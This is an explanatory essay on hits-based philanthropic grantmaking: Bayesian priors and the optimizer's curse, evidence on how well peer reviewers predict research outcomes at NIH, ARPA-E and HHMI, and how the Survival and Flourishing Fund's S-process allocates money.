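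A lognormal prior allows for hits. It assumes that the natural logarithm of a grant's value follows a normal curve, so grants differ by multiples and a few are worth far more than the rest. If the median grant is worth 1 and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 1, about one grant in 700 is worth 20 or more. Estimation errors are also multiples. If the standard deviation of the log error is 0.3 for grant A and 1.5 for grant B, A's estimate is typically within a factor of 1.35 of the true value, and B's within a factor of about 4.5.

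The funder now applies the same weighted average to the logarithms. It adds half of the remaining variance before converting back, because the average of this skewed distribution lies above its median. Grant A is worth about 2.9 and grant B about 3.6, so grant B ranks higher.

The size of its lead depends on how much the funder thinks grants vary. In the table, the two estimates and their log errors stay the same, and only the spread of the prior changes.

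| Standard deviation of the logarithm | Share of all value in the best tenth of grants | Grant A | Grant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22% | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 39% | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 76% | 3.1 | 14 |

The two grants tie at a spread of about 0.86, where the best tenth holds about a third of the value. Two funders could therefore agree on every estimate and error and still choose different grants, because one expects more of the value to come from hits.

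The prior should describe how much grants differ in expected value before anybody knows the results. The innovation data that Scherer and Harhoff collected describe results after the fact, so they don't settle the comparison in grant B's favour, even though the top tenth of projects supplied 48% to 93% of returns. In a lottery, for example, every ticket is worth the same before the draw, so an unusually high estimate for one ticket must be a mistake. If the innovation returns were lognormal, grant B would still win as long as differences in the projects' prospects explained at least about half of the variation in the 48% case, or about a tenth in the 93% case, with luck explaining the rest. A hits-based funder's confidence depends on this proportion, which nobody has measured for research grants.

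Toby Ord, a philosopher who co-founded Giving What We Can, agreed with Karnofsky that donors should adjust their estimates towards a prior, but disputed its shape. He thought the right prior for Pascal's mugging was neither normal nor lognormal, and that even global health programmes don't quite fit a lognormal curve, because some do harm and others save more money than they cost. Karnofsky replied that most of his argument didn't depend on the exact shape. His result about exaggeration does depend on how the error grows, however. With the lognormal prior and a fixed log error of 1.5, raising grant B's estimate tenfold doubles its corrected value. Exaggeration lowers the corrected value only if wilder claims also have larger log errors, as a mugger's presumably do.

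Shrinkage can also change whether a grant clears the bar. The imaginary vaccine grant from earlier had an estimated return of 3,000, and the bar was slightly over 2,000. Suppose the true returns of proposals and the error in the estimate both have a log standard deviation of 1. If the median proposal returns 1,000, the vaccine grant's corrected return is about 2,200, and the funder should approve it. If the median is 500, the corrected return is about 1,600, and the funder should refuse it.

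That median is hard to find. Karnofsky asked whether the prior for a deworming charity should come from other deworming charities, all health charities, all charities or all altruistic spending, and noted that nobody had the average for any of these groups. He thought he would lose accuracy if he wrote down only the parts of his prior he could justify, so he preferred to state his intuition openly and let others criticise it. In *Worldview Diversification (2016)*, he calculated that campaigns to free hens from cages might do 10,000 times as much good per dollar as bed nets, if a year of a hen's life matters as much as a year of a person's. He noted that a proper adjustment should narrow this gap, but he couldn't say by how much and left the adjustment out.

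### One chain of reasoning or many

Karnofsky developed his preference for intuition in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). In sequence thinking, a person uses a single model, breaking a decision into questions, making a best guess at each and accepting whatever the guesses together imply. In cluster thinking, a person weighs the conclusions of several perspectives, such as a calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar projects, and limits how much any uncertain perspective can count. A shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times as good as another gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is 10 times as good.

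His example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research towards space colonisation. A sequence thinker halves the vaccine estimate twice, for optimistic evidence and for doubts about the organisation. She cuts the space estimate successively by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95%, leaving 1/8,000 of the original. Even after these cuts, the space charity wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the vaccine charity's. An estimate based on the number of people who might one day live in space can easily exceed that. A cluster thinker counts the calculation as one uncertain point in favour of the space charity, weighs it against several firmer points in favour of the vaccines, and chooses the vaccines.

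Karnofsky argued that when an estimate multiplies a series of probabilities, one bad guess can ruin the result. The economist Robin Hanson had reasoned that signing up for cryonics (freezing one's body in the hope of revival) was worthwhile if ten statements were true, and he gave each a probability of 50% to 80%. At 65% each, the chance that all ten are true is about 1.3%. If one of them should have been given a probability of one in 100,000, that estimate is 65,000 times too high. Karnofsky added that good forecasting systems combine several models and don't let one extreme result dominate. He also noted that a drunk person with a clever argument for jumping off something should ignore the argument, however large the promised benefit.

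Cluster thinking favours judgment over a single model, because nobody has a formula for how much each perspective should count, so a person has to decide. But the post gives less support to hits-based giving than to judgment in general. Two of the perspectives Karnofsky trusted most were expert opinion and a presumption that what seems normal is good, and both would count against the unusual projects he wanted Open Philanthropy to fund in 2016. He still left room for such projects, because he thought novel ideas were usually flawed but often contained an important insight. He therefore thought it was worth betting on one if the bet would get the idea tested and improved without displacing a better bet. He also wanted funders to explore with sequence thinking and choose with cluster thinking, and he thought the world needed more sequence thinking.

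Robert Wiblin objected in the comments that cluster thinking probably improves the typical outcome at the expense of the average one. It limits the damage from a single mistake, but it also discounts the rare argument that is much more important than the others, so its failures come when the stakes are highest. The lognormal example shows the same trade-off. Grant A has the higher median, about 2.7 against 2.5, and is better 54% of the time, but grant B has the higher average because it is sometimes far better.

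Karnofsky denied that cluster thinking improves only the median, citing a formal model published alongside his post. Cotton-Barratt replied that the model's worked example had confused medians with averages. Karnofsky conceded that the averages were so much higher that even the pessimistic models implied a very high expected value, but maintained that the overall pattern was the same. The concession matters because hits-based giving relies on the average.

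Commenters also raised the danger of rationalisation. Helen Toner noted that someone weighing many perspectives looks very similar to someone who finds a new excuse whenever an old one fails. Nick Beckstead, a former GiveWell employee, worried about making such excuses himself, since a person with ten arguments can lose one and feel just as sure. Karnofsky agreed that the two kinds of people are often hard to tell apart and said he had mistaken each for the other.

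### Whether judgment escapes the curse

A grantmaker who funds whatever excites her most is also choosing the highest of many noisy estimates, although she never writes them down. Suppose she sees 50 proposals whose true quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in her impressions also have a standard deviation of 1. Her favourite will seem about 3.2 better than the average proposal but will really be about 1.6 better, so half of the apparent advantage is error. If her errors are twice as large, her favourite will seem 5.0 better and really be 1.0 better. Worse judgment therefore leaves her more excited about a weaker project, and she cannot tell from the excitement itself how good her judgment is.

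A staff member who relies on her impression of a project can't apply Karnofsky's formula, because it requires the size of her error. An analyst who writes down her guesses doesn't know her exact error, but colleagues can at least test those guesses. A funder that acts on the strongest enthusiasm among several staff members selects for overestimates twice, first among staff and then among projects. If five people form independent impressions of a worthless project, each with a standard error of 1, the most favourable impression will on average be 1.16 above the project's true value.

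In *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), Christian Smith, who had been the point person on GiveWell's main cost-effectiveness analyses, argued that the optimizer's curse also affects informal judgment. Someone who feels a group is worth funding because the issue is huge and the group has a small chance of solving it is, he argued, still comparing uncertain estimates and picking the best. Smith allowed that drawing on several perspectives might reduce the resulting disappointment, but he wrote in a later comment that doing so "definitely doesn't make the Optimizer's Curse a non-issue".

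Averaging several opinions helps most when their errors are unrelated. The average of four independent opinions has half the error of one. If the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.5, because the four people read the same papers and talk to each other, averaging cuts the error by only about a fifth. This is a worry for Open Philanthropy's approach, which relied on advice from close networks of friends and specialists.

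Judgment limits the effect of extreme errors better than a formula does. A calculation can be wrong by a factor of a thousand, while a person's enthusiasm probably doesn't vary that much. But this narrower range also stops a grantmaker from responding fully to a project that really is a thousand times better.

Christian Smith was just as sceptical of the correction. A prior needs data on how past grants turned out, and most philanthropic programmes have never been rigorously evaluated. He thought that inventing a prior was a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's term for a solution that replaces a hard problem with a harder one. He imagined himself putting the chance that somebody will emulate a whole human brain in his lifetime at one in 10,000, then one in 100, then settling on one in 1,000. He thought such numbers shouldn't have the same standing as the odds of a coin toss.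 He also thought that Karnofsky's gut adjustment wasn't really Bayesian, because anybody who can describe a prior can do the calculation.

One answer to him is that a funder can't avoid having a prior. Taking an estimate literally amounts to assuming that every possible value was equally likely beforehand, which no funder believes. Even a poor prior can improve on that. Suppose the true values of grants average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, but the funder assumes a standard deviation of 1. If an estimate of 4 has a standard error of 1, the funder corrects it to 2.5. The right answer is 1.6, so the correction removes more than half of the excess. A hits-based funder would worry more about underestimating the spread, because it might then turn down a hit. If the true standard deviation is 1 and the funder assumes 0.5, it corrects the same estimate to 1.6 when the right answer is 2.5.

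A funder can also estimate the prior from the estimates themselves, using hierarchical Bayesian analysis. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer’s curse*, notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and one he co-wrote a year later both use this method. The variance of a set of estimates is roughly the variance of the true values plus the variance of the errors. If the estimates for 100 similar grants have a variance of 5 and the errors have a variance of 4, the true values have a variance of 1, and a funder should keep only a fifth of each estimate's distance from the average. If the errors have a variance of 4.9, it should keep only a fiftieth. The method needs no outside data on typical grants, but it is very sensitive to the size of the errors. Global health funders can partly gauge the size of their errors by comparing early estimates with later trials. For this reason, Christian Smith thought the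 curse was a smaller problem for GiveWell than for many other organisations in effective altruism.

He offered no formula of his own, but suggested looking for projects that seem promising under several different models, learning more about a field before assigning probabilities, and funding some work whose results arrive soon enough to show when the models fail. These steps mostly reduce the error in estimates rather than adjust for it, and they would help a grantmaker as much as an analyst.

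Funders still refer to the argument in Karnofsky's 2011 post. Alex Berger pointed readers to it in February 2026, when the blogger titotal explained the optimizer's curse to effective altruists in *The best cause will disappoint you*. Coefficient Giving's tracked forecasts could reveal part of the error in its staff's judgment, but only for grants it made. To find out how much of a grantmaker's enthusiasm is error, a funder would also need to know what happened to the proposals she rejected.

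## How well experts pick research

Hits-based giving needs people who can tell a promising long shot from a hopeless one. Public science funders have recorded expert judgments of research proposals for decades, and researchers have compared some of those judgments with what the projects later produced. These comparisons help show how well people can make that distinction.

Some of the largest records of how experts rate research proposals come from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. A panel of scientists scores each application, and the NIH turns the score into a percentile by ranking it against others that the panel saw. Lower percentiles are better, so an application at the 5th percentile scored better than about 95% of them. The NIH then funds applications mostly in that order until the money runs out.

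### Whether better scores go with better research

In 2015, two economists compared the peer-review percentile scores of about 137,000 grants the NIH made between 1980 and 2008 with the papers, citations and patents that followed. Among applications from the same panel and year, and from applicants with similar publications, past grants, careers and institutions, a score 10 percentile points worse was associated with about 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer papers. The scores therefore contained information that wasn't in the applicants' CVs. In Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*, Lars Lefgren, an outside economist, said the results suggest that reviewers "do on average have a clue".

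Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better, because the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within that group, the percentile explained about 1% of the variation in citations, and only grants at the 2nd percentile or better clearly stood out. If the NIH had to drop half of these grants and chose by score, a grant from the more-cited half would have a 58% chance of being kept, compared with 50% in a lottery. Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile of zero, the best possible, 17% produced no citations.

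The two analyses conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Fang and colleagues' figures imply a difference of about 9.6 citations per percentile point, so grants at the 5th percentile should average 96 more citations than grants at the 15th. That is a third of the full-sample average of 291. But citations to individual grants vary around this trend with a standard deviation of about 600, so the score is a very weak predictor for any one grant. The extra third would matter to a funder making thousands of grants, but a funder making 20 might never notice it, because luck alone typically moves the average of 20 grants by about 135 citations.

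Fang and colleagues also found no significant difference between neighbouring percentiles beyond the 2nd, but with roughly 5,000 grants at each percentile, that comparison couldn't reliably detect a gap of 9.6 citations. Their more serious concern was that newer papers collect more citations and newer grants tend to have better scores, which could link scores to citations even if reviewers had no skill. The economists had removed most of this effect by comparing grants within the same year.

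Explaining 1% of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1. Kerr and colleagues found about the same correlation for venture capital partners who scored their own investments. These two very different groups of experts were about equally bad at ranking projects that had already passed a first selection.

### What funded projects can't show

That first selection usually makes experts look less skilled than they are. Suppose that scores have a correlation of 0.5 with later output among all applicants, and that the funder supports the top fifth. If scores and output both follow a bell-shaped curve, the correlation among the funded projects is only about 0.26, because their scores vary much less than those of all applicants. By the same calculation, the NIH correlation of 0.09 within the best-scored fifth corresponds to about 0.19 among all applicants, which is still weak.

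Funding some proposals out of rank order also makes reviewers look less skilled than they are. A poorly scored proposal is funded only if someone sees another reason to support it, so the low scorers in the data are better than typical low scorers. About 1% of the NIH grants had percentiles worse than 50, and they did better than their scores implied. The economists took this as a sign that the programme officers who made these exceptions were finding good projects that the panels had missed.

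Comparing winners with rejected applicants can overstate how well funders pick research. Grant money lets a laboratory hire people and buy equipment, so winners would publish more than losers even if the funder chose them by lottery.

Even a complete record of grant scores and results can mislead, as an example in *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) shows. In 1980 Mario Capecchi applied to the NIH for funding for three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it had almost no chance of working. The NIH funded the application anyway, and Capecchi put nearly all his effort into the third project. It worked, and he shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2007. A study comparing the grant's score with its later papers would credit the reviewers with a success, even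 though they had advised against the project that produced it.

### How far reviewers agree

A funder who relies on one expert should want to know whether another would agree. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the NIH's review procedure and examined how 43 reviewers judged 25 applications. The result seemed to depend more on which reviewer got the application than on the proposed research. According to Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, each reviewer was consistent, but reviewers differed in how they turned the number of weaknesses into a score, so two reviewers could find the same weaknesses and disagree about whether to fund the work.

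*Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (2017), a presentation by two of the researchers, Carnes and Pier, reports agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After panels discussed the applications, agreement rose to 0.67 within panels but was −0.05 between them. A team's confidence in a grant after a meeting may therefore show only that its members can persuade one another.

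The sample exaggerates the problem somewhat. Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* explains that the NIH had eventually funded all of these proposals, some at once and others after revision. Reviewers might agree much more if some proposals were hopeless. A larger experiment partly tested this by giving 412 scientists three proposals each from a set of 48, half of which the NIH had turned down. Agreement was still low.

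Real funding decisions in Norway look a little better. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four funders and published their analysis plan before running the analysis. They estimated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications and not from who happened to read them. For a single reviewer it ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. Averaging several reviewers raises it according to the formula

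*reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)*

where r is the reliability of one reviewer and k is the number of reviewers. The funders typically used three to five reviewers, which gave averages with a reliability of 0.50 to 0.65. Reaching 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, would take 8 reviewers at the funder with the most reliable reviews and 14 at the one with the least.

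The statistical case for committees is that averaging several reviewers' scores picks better proposals than relying on one reviewer. Suppose a funder wants the best of 50 proposals, each reviewer has a reliability of 0.25, and a proposal's quality is defined as the average opinion of a very large group of similar reviewers. One reviewer's favourite will on average be 1.1 standard deviations better than the typical proposal, and the favourite of four reviewers averaged together will be 1.7 better. Perfect judgment would find one 2.2 better. Karnofsky argued for few decision-makers because he thought the most valuable ideas are those that such a large group undervalues. Reliability can't settle whether he was right, because reviewers who share a prejudice will also agree with one another.

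Hesselberg and colleagues expected reviewers chosen by a funder for their subject knowledge to agree more than general panel members, but the specialists disagreed about 15% more. That is awkward for a funder whose method depends on specialists. However, specialists may disagree because they notice more, and the funders hadn't assigned reviewers at random. Lasting differences between individual reviewers accounted for only 3% of the variation in disagreement, so a funder would gain little by finding the harsh reviewers and adjusting their scores. This fits poorly with Hamilton's account, in which reviewers differ mainly in how severely they mark. Differences between applications accounted for more of the variation in the Norwegian data, and the model left over half unexplained.

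Some studies find that reviewers disagree, but *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement among the experts, usually three per proposal, who judged applications to a large European Union programme for researchers. The paper suggests that this may be partly because the applications were of high quality. If nearly every proposal gets a high mark, reviewers will agree even if they can't pick out the best one.

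Reviewer disagreement matters most to a hits-based funder if it is concentrated on unusual ideas. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) argue that it is, since novel ideas seldom get high marks from every reviewer. Agencies typically fund the proposals with the highest average scores, but biomedical researchers in a choice experiment preferred projects on which reviewers disagreed. The experiment measured preferences, so it doesn't show whether those projects turn out better.

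### Letting one person overrule the reviewers

At ARPA-E, a US government agency for high-risk energy technology, outside experts score each proposal, but a programme director who knows the field recommends which ones to fund, rather than the agency simply choosing those with the highest average scores. The head of the agency nearly always agrees. Programme directors serve three-year terms, so they have little reason to build a record of safe choices. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) concluded that this culture encourages risk-taking.

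Because the agency collects reviewers' scores but doesn't have to follow them, researchers can see what difference the directors make. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, examined 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, with three reviews each on average. Of the 165 projects that had finished, 55% would not have been funded if the agency had chosen the proposals with the highest average scores in each programme. Among proposals with the same average, directors favoured those on which reviewers disagreed. They tended to choose proposals that at least one reviewer had rated very highly, even if another had given a low score. They also favoured proposals that reviewers called creative. In interviews, some directors said they ignored the scores and read the comments.

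The projects that directors had chosen against the scores did about as well as the others. Goldstein and Kearney compared publications, patent applications and signs of commercial interest, such as private investment or a new company. Two of their 15 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. Projects with one especially low score were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application and 11 points less likely to produce any of the three outputs. Chance alone would produce one or two such differences at the significance level they used, but a harsh reviewer may sometimes have spotted a real flaw.

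If the reviewers' scores had predicted success well and the directors had known nothing more, the low-scored projects should have done worse. So either the scores contained little information or the directors' own knowledge made up for what the reviewers disliked, and these results can't show which. If the scores contained little information, a director who picked at random from the acceptable proposals would also have matched the reviewers.

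The sample is also too small to rule out large effects. Overall, 32% of projects attracted commercial interest. The rate was 3 points higher for low-scored projects, but the margin of error runs from about 14 points lower to 20 points higher. The data also leave out the high-scored proposals that directors rejected. If those would have outperformed the projects funded in their place, discretion worsened the agency's results in a way these data can't show. Most of the projects were too young to have changed how anyone produces energy. Kearney is also an investor with a firm that supports some companies ARPA-E has funded.

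For a hits-based funder, the study's most useful finding is that the discretion of ARPA-E's directors changed which projects were funded without an obvious drop in early output. The study doesn't show that directors find more hits. The directors also decide after reading several independent written reviews, and applicants can reply to the criticisms. A grantmaker who consults a few trusted contacts has less information and leaves no scores that anyone could later compare with her choices.

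### Choosing people instead of projects

Karnofsky preferred to back strong leaders and let them decide what to do. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American non-profit, runs its investigator programme this way. It appoints scientists for about five years, typically renews them at least once, and lets them change direction at any time. The first review is lenient, and scientists who lose the appointment still get two years of reduced funding. The usual NIH grant pays for a defined project over three to five years, and renewal is less forgiving of failure.

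Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes who still had to compete for NIH grants. They gave more weight to prize winners who resembled HHMI's choices in publications, funding, career stage and field. The HHMI scientists then published 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers among the most-cited 1%. They also published 35% more flops, papers that attracted less attention than the least-cited paper they had written before their appointment.

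The economists took the extra flops as evidence that HHMI's money had led scientists to take more risks, and that HHMI hadn't merely picked rising stars. But the scientists also wrote 39% more papers, so 35% more flops means that the average paper was about as likely to flop as before. Better evidence of risk-taking is that their topics changed more after the appointment and included newer subjects. The applications they still made to the NIH also got worse scores than those of the prize winners, as one would expect if they were proposing less conventional work.

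It is still partly unclear whether the gain came from the choice of people or the terms of the funding. The economists matched the two groups on everything they could measure, but they couldn't measure what HHMI's jury learned from reading each finalist's plans closely. If the jury could recognise a scientist who was about to do her best work, some of the 96% gain came from selection. Some may also have come from HHMI's large research budgets, or from its prestige, which could attract citations and talented students. The funding terms probably contributed something, since good selection alone doesn't explain why the scientists changed topics, but the figures aren't enough to determine how much.

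HHMI's choices are a poor model for finding unknown people. Its jury looked for candidates who had already produced a high-impact paper without their former mentor, and took NIH grants as a sign that they could manage a laboratory. This approach is closer to Coefficient Giving's current emphasis on track records than to Karnofsky's hope of finding people whom few others appreciate.

The theory behind the comparison also gives a reason against staged funding. In a model by Gustavo Manso, one of the three economists, a funder best encourages exploration by promising not to drop people after early failure, even if dropping them would by then be the sensible choice. Project Tailwind's small first grants limit the money lost on a bad choice, as a venture firm's staged investments do, but founders who expect a decision within a year may prefer work that can show results by then.

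### The funder's own forecasts

Philanthropic funders rarely have 100,000 scored grants to analyse, but they can record their forecasts. Coefficient Giving says that tracking its staff's forecasts steadily improves their judgment, though its statement on hits-based giving includes no accuracy figures to support this.

The close match between forecasts and results that Hickman reported is evidence of good calibration, which is different from the ability to pick successful projects. Suppose ten of 100 projects will succeed. One grantmaker gives all of them a 10% chance. Another gives 16 of them a 50% chance, of which eight succeed, and gives the other 84 about a 2% chance, of which two succeed. Both are well calibrated, but only the second grantmaker's forecasts help a funder choose between the projects. To judge a grantmaker's skill at choosing, a funder would need to report how much higher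 her forecasts were for projects that succeeded than for projects that failed.

A forecast can also be right about a grant that achieved nothing important, if it predicted only that the team would finish its experiment. Coefficient Giving says that many of its science projects complete their research without materially advancing the field, while others stall. Like the NIH data, the forecasts leave out the projects that the funder turned down.

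### Finding the very best proposals

Experts seem to agree more easily on what to reject than on what to fund. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* used a hypothetical funding cut-off to measure how often two reviewers put an application on the same side of it. They agreed on 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones, and greater expertise made no difference.

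Much of that gap could arise even if reviewers had no skill. If two reviewers each approved a random 20% of applications, the second would reject 80% of those the first rejected but approve only 20% of those the first approved. The unfundable range also covered three-quarters of the scoring scale, so two reviewers could give a poor application very different scores and still both reject it.

The NIH data, by contrast, suggest that reviewers have some ability to recognise exceptional work, mainly among the few proposals they like most. Among funded grants, a percentile score 10 points worse was associated with about 22% fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1%, compared with 15% fewer citations overall. Better scores were not associated with fewer papers that hardly anyone cited. This doesn't mean that reviewers can't recognise bad work, because the data cover only funded grants and the panels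 had already turned down most of the weak applications. Fang and colleagues, despite their scepticism, also found that grants in the top two percentiles outperformed the rest.

The advantage is small in absolute terms. Grants with percentiles near zero produced about 0.05 more papers in the top 0.1% than grants near the 10th percentile, or one extra paper for every 20 grants. Between the 20th and 30th percentiles, the score made almost no difference. A funder that backs the proposals its experts like most can expect a few more exceptional results than one that treats all respectable proposals alike, but most of the favourites will still disappoint. The scores were also averages across a whole panel, so they offer less support for backing a proposal that one person strongly favours and everyone else doubts.

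Papers in the top 0.1% are much more common than the hits Karnofsky had in mind. The NIH sample of 137,000 grants contains several thousand of them, or roughly 0.05 per grant. The sample might include only a handful of successes on the scale of the contraceptive pill, which is too few to test whether anyone's scores or enthusiasm could have predicted them.

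## Selection methods that turn judgment into numbers

A funder can rely on informed enthusiasts, as Karnofsky wanted, and still ask them to write down their judgments as numbers. Some funders of AI safety research collect these numbers with software. Others give individuals a budget and record how they spend it. The method affects how much anyone can learn from the records later.

### How the S-process divides the money

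The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes Jaan Tallinn's money mainly through the S-process (the S stands for simulation). Andrew Critch, Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed it, according to *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations*. Critch also co-founded Jacob Tsimerman's institute, and Habryka runs the organisation behind the online forum LessWrong.

Tallinn picks a group of recommenders for each round. They read applications, interview some of the applicants and discuss the applications in a few long meetings. Each recommender then draws a curve for each applicant, showing how much good one more dollar would do at each level of funding. If a small organization needs $100,000 to keep going and has no plans to grow, its curve starts high and drops to nearly nothing after $100,000.

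Tallinn draws the same kind of curve for each recommender, showing how much he values letting that person direct another dollar. These curves set each recommender's share of the money. The software then takes the recommenders in turn, each time moving $1,000 from that recommender's share to the applicant whose next dollar they value most, taking into account what everyone else has already given. It stops when the shares run out. In 2025 Tallinn could also change the final amounts himself.

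A small example shows how this differs from averaging. Ana and Ben are recommenders with $200,000 each, the software allocates $100,000 at a time, and three applicants are seeking funding. The table shows the value per dollar that each recommender assigns to each applicant's first and second $100,000.

| Applicant | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory group | 9, then 7 | 0, then 0 | 4.5, then 3.5 |
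| Benchmark team | 5, then 4 | 8, then 6 | 6.5, then 5 |
| Training course | 6, then 5 | 7, then 5 | 6.5, then 5 |

A committee that allocated the whole $400,000 by the average would give $200,000 each to the benchmark team and the course, and nothing to the theory group. In the S-process, Ana gives her first $100,000 to the theory group (9) and Ben gives his to the benchmark team (8). On Ana's next turn, the benchmark team already has Ben's money, so she compares its second $100,000 (4) with the theory group's second (7) and the course's first (6), and funds the theory group again. Ben gives his remaining money to the course (7). The theory group ends up with half the budget, although Ben thinks it is worthless.

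If Tallinn trusted Ben more, and so gave him $300,000 and Ana $100,000, the theory group would get $100,000, the benchmark team $200,000 and the course $100,000. The donor can therefore limit an enthusiast's influence without having an opinion about theory.

The software compares Ana's numbers only with one another, so she gains nothing by multiplying all of them by ten. A simple average would reward that exaggeration, because the theory group's first $100,000 would then average 45 and rank first. But Ana can still gain by understating her interest in the course if she expects Ben to fund it.

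The fund also keeps some of the committee's approach by adding an artificial recommender whose curves are the average of everyone's, scaled so that each person has equal influence. This lets an applicant that several people rate fairly highly get money without being anybody's favourite.

### What the recommenders have time to judge

The S-process gave out about $9.6 million in a 2021 round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports $34.33 million in recommendations from twelve recommenders, above the $10–20 million the fund had expected. About 86% of the money went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

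Six recommenders worked in the Main Track and three each in the Freedom and Fairness tracks, which paid special attention to how AI might concentrate power or leave people behind. The fund had planned $2–4 million for the Freedom track, but its recommenders directed $13.99 million, nearly as much as the Main recommenders' $14.97 million. Fairness recommenders directed $1.8 million and the artificial average $3.58 million. At most $1.11 million of the Freedom recommenders' money went to projects that only targeted freedom, because that was the fund's total for such projects. Tallinn's curves set the shares, so he evidently trusted the Freedom recommenders' general judgment more than he had planned to.

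About a third of the awards on the published list got money from one track and nothing from the other two or from the average. Principles of Intelligence, a research organisation, received $1,014,000, all but $12,000 of it from Freedom recommenders. That fits the champion in the small case, but recommenders who gave nothing didn't necessarily dislike a project. They may have valued its first dollars highly and then found that someone else had already provided them. The list also groups recommenders by track, so outsiders can't see whether one person or three supported an award.

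The recommenders have little time for each applicant. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a recommender in 2021, 2024 and 2025, wrote that each recommender in 2024 had well over 100 charities to assess, and that roughly $1 million depended on one person's decisions (Mowshowitz, 2024, *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*). He read most applications once and looked at a few of the documents. Even for the most promising ones, he usually spent only 30 to 60 minutes on the phone. He felt most confident when he had a single signal that was hard to fake, such as someone he trusted working on the project or vouching for it. He agreed that this favours insiders and said he didn't know how to fix it. In 2025 he again spent well beyond the required hours but still could not seriously investigate every promising application (Mowshowitz, 2025, *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*).

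The pool grew again in 2026, from about 120 proposals the year before to about 200. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a post by a first-time recommender in that round who thinks they read no application in full, complains that the fund told recommenders to expect 30 hours of work but required much more. The organisers replied that they had asked people to skim all 200 proposals but form opinions on only 50. Thirty hours would then allow 36 minutes for each of the 50, with no time left for skimming or meetings.

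The post also describes numbers that didn't match people's views. One experienced recommender's curves assigned no value to money beyond $1.7 million for any applicant. When the writer objected, the recommender changed them so that some applicants could use more. A commenter who thought he might be that person agreed with the criticism in general, though he felt the $1.7 million figure made more sense in context. The limit, if it was a mistake, could have shifted large sums, and a colleague could catch it only because the curves were written down.

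There may be more mistakes of this kind in the matching pledges, in which Tallinn promises money if an organisation raises some from others. These pledges made up about $9.7 million of the recommendations in 2025. The writer suspects that several recommenders in 2026 kept the default settings for these pledges, so the software may have used preferences that nobody held.

In 2021 recommenders defined each applicant's curve by the value of the first dollar, the amount at which more money stopped being useful, and how sharply the curve bent between them. With a straight line, the value of another dollar to an applicant who could use $100,000 fell to 20% of its starting level after the first $80,000, compared with 84% for an applicant who could use $500,000. Asking for more therefore made it easier to get the first $80,000. By 2024 recommenders could draw the curve in separate pieces, and Mowshowitz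 deliberately marked down applicants whose requests seemed too large.

### What the curves leave behind

An S-process curve is a cost-effectiveness estimate without the usual model behind it. A recommender only has to judge how much better one use of money is than another. She doesn't have to list the steps from grant to benefit or put a probability on each one. She can therefore assess 50 organisations in a few dozen hours, but her colleagues have fewer assumptions to dispute than they would with a vaccine estimate.

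Unlike Coefficient Giving's forecasts, the record also covers applicants who receive no money, and the software logs every edit. In a few years, the fund could ask knowledgeable people to rate what all the applicants had achieved, without telling them who had received money, and then see whose curves came closest. The fund would have to allow for the effect of the money itself. The raters would still have to decide what counts as good work, because the curves don't predict any particular event.

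The recommenders also change from round to round, so each person's track record builds slowly. Tallinn sets their shares before he can know how well they chose.

In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), staff used the stored curves to recalculate the grants as if the round had been $5 million larger, and again as if it had been $15 million larger. With $5 million more, the largest extra sum, $780,000, would have gone to SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. With $15 million more, METR, which tests AI models, would have received an additional $1.21 million. Other donors can use these figures, which a yes-or-no vote couldn't provide, without asking the recommenders to meet again.

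The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $20–40 million in 2026, including through separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. Each round takes about six to eight months.

Habryka has also started Lightcone Commons, a platform that uses the S-process. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that applicants answer four questions, and anybody giving at least $100,000 this year can take part as a funder. Funders can follow the evaluators they trust, choose grants themselves, or do both. Mowshowitz concedes that people can game the turn-taking somewhat, but he thinks others would notice. The platform expected to give out about $20 million in its first round, and Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* reports that those grants are now decided.

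Evaluators on the new platform get 2% of the money that follows their advice, and the platform takes 3%. An evaluator whose advice moves $2 million would earn $40,000. The 2% fee pays for time that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders complained they lacked. It also rewards evaluators for persuading funders, who decide long before anyone knows how the grants turned out.

### When one approval is enough

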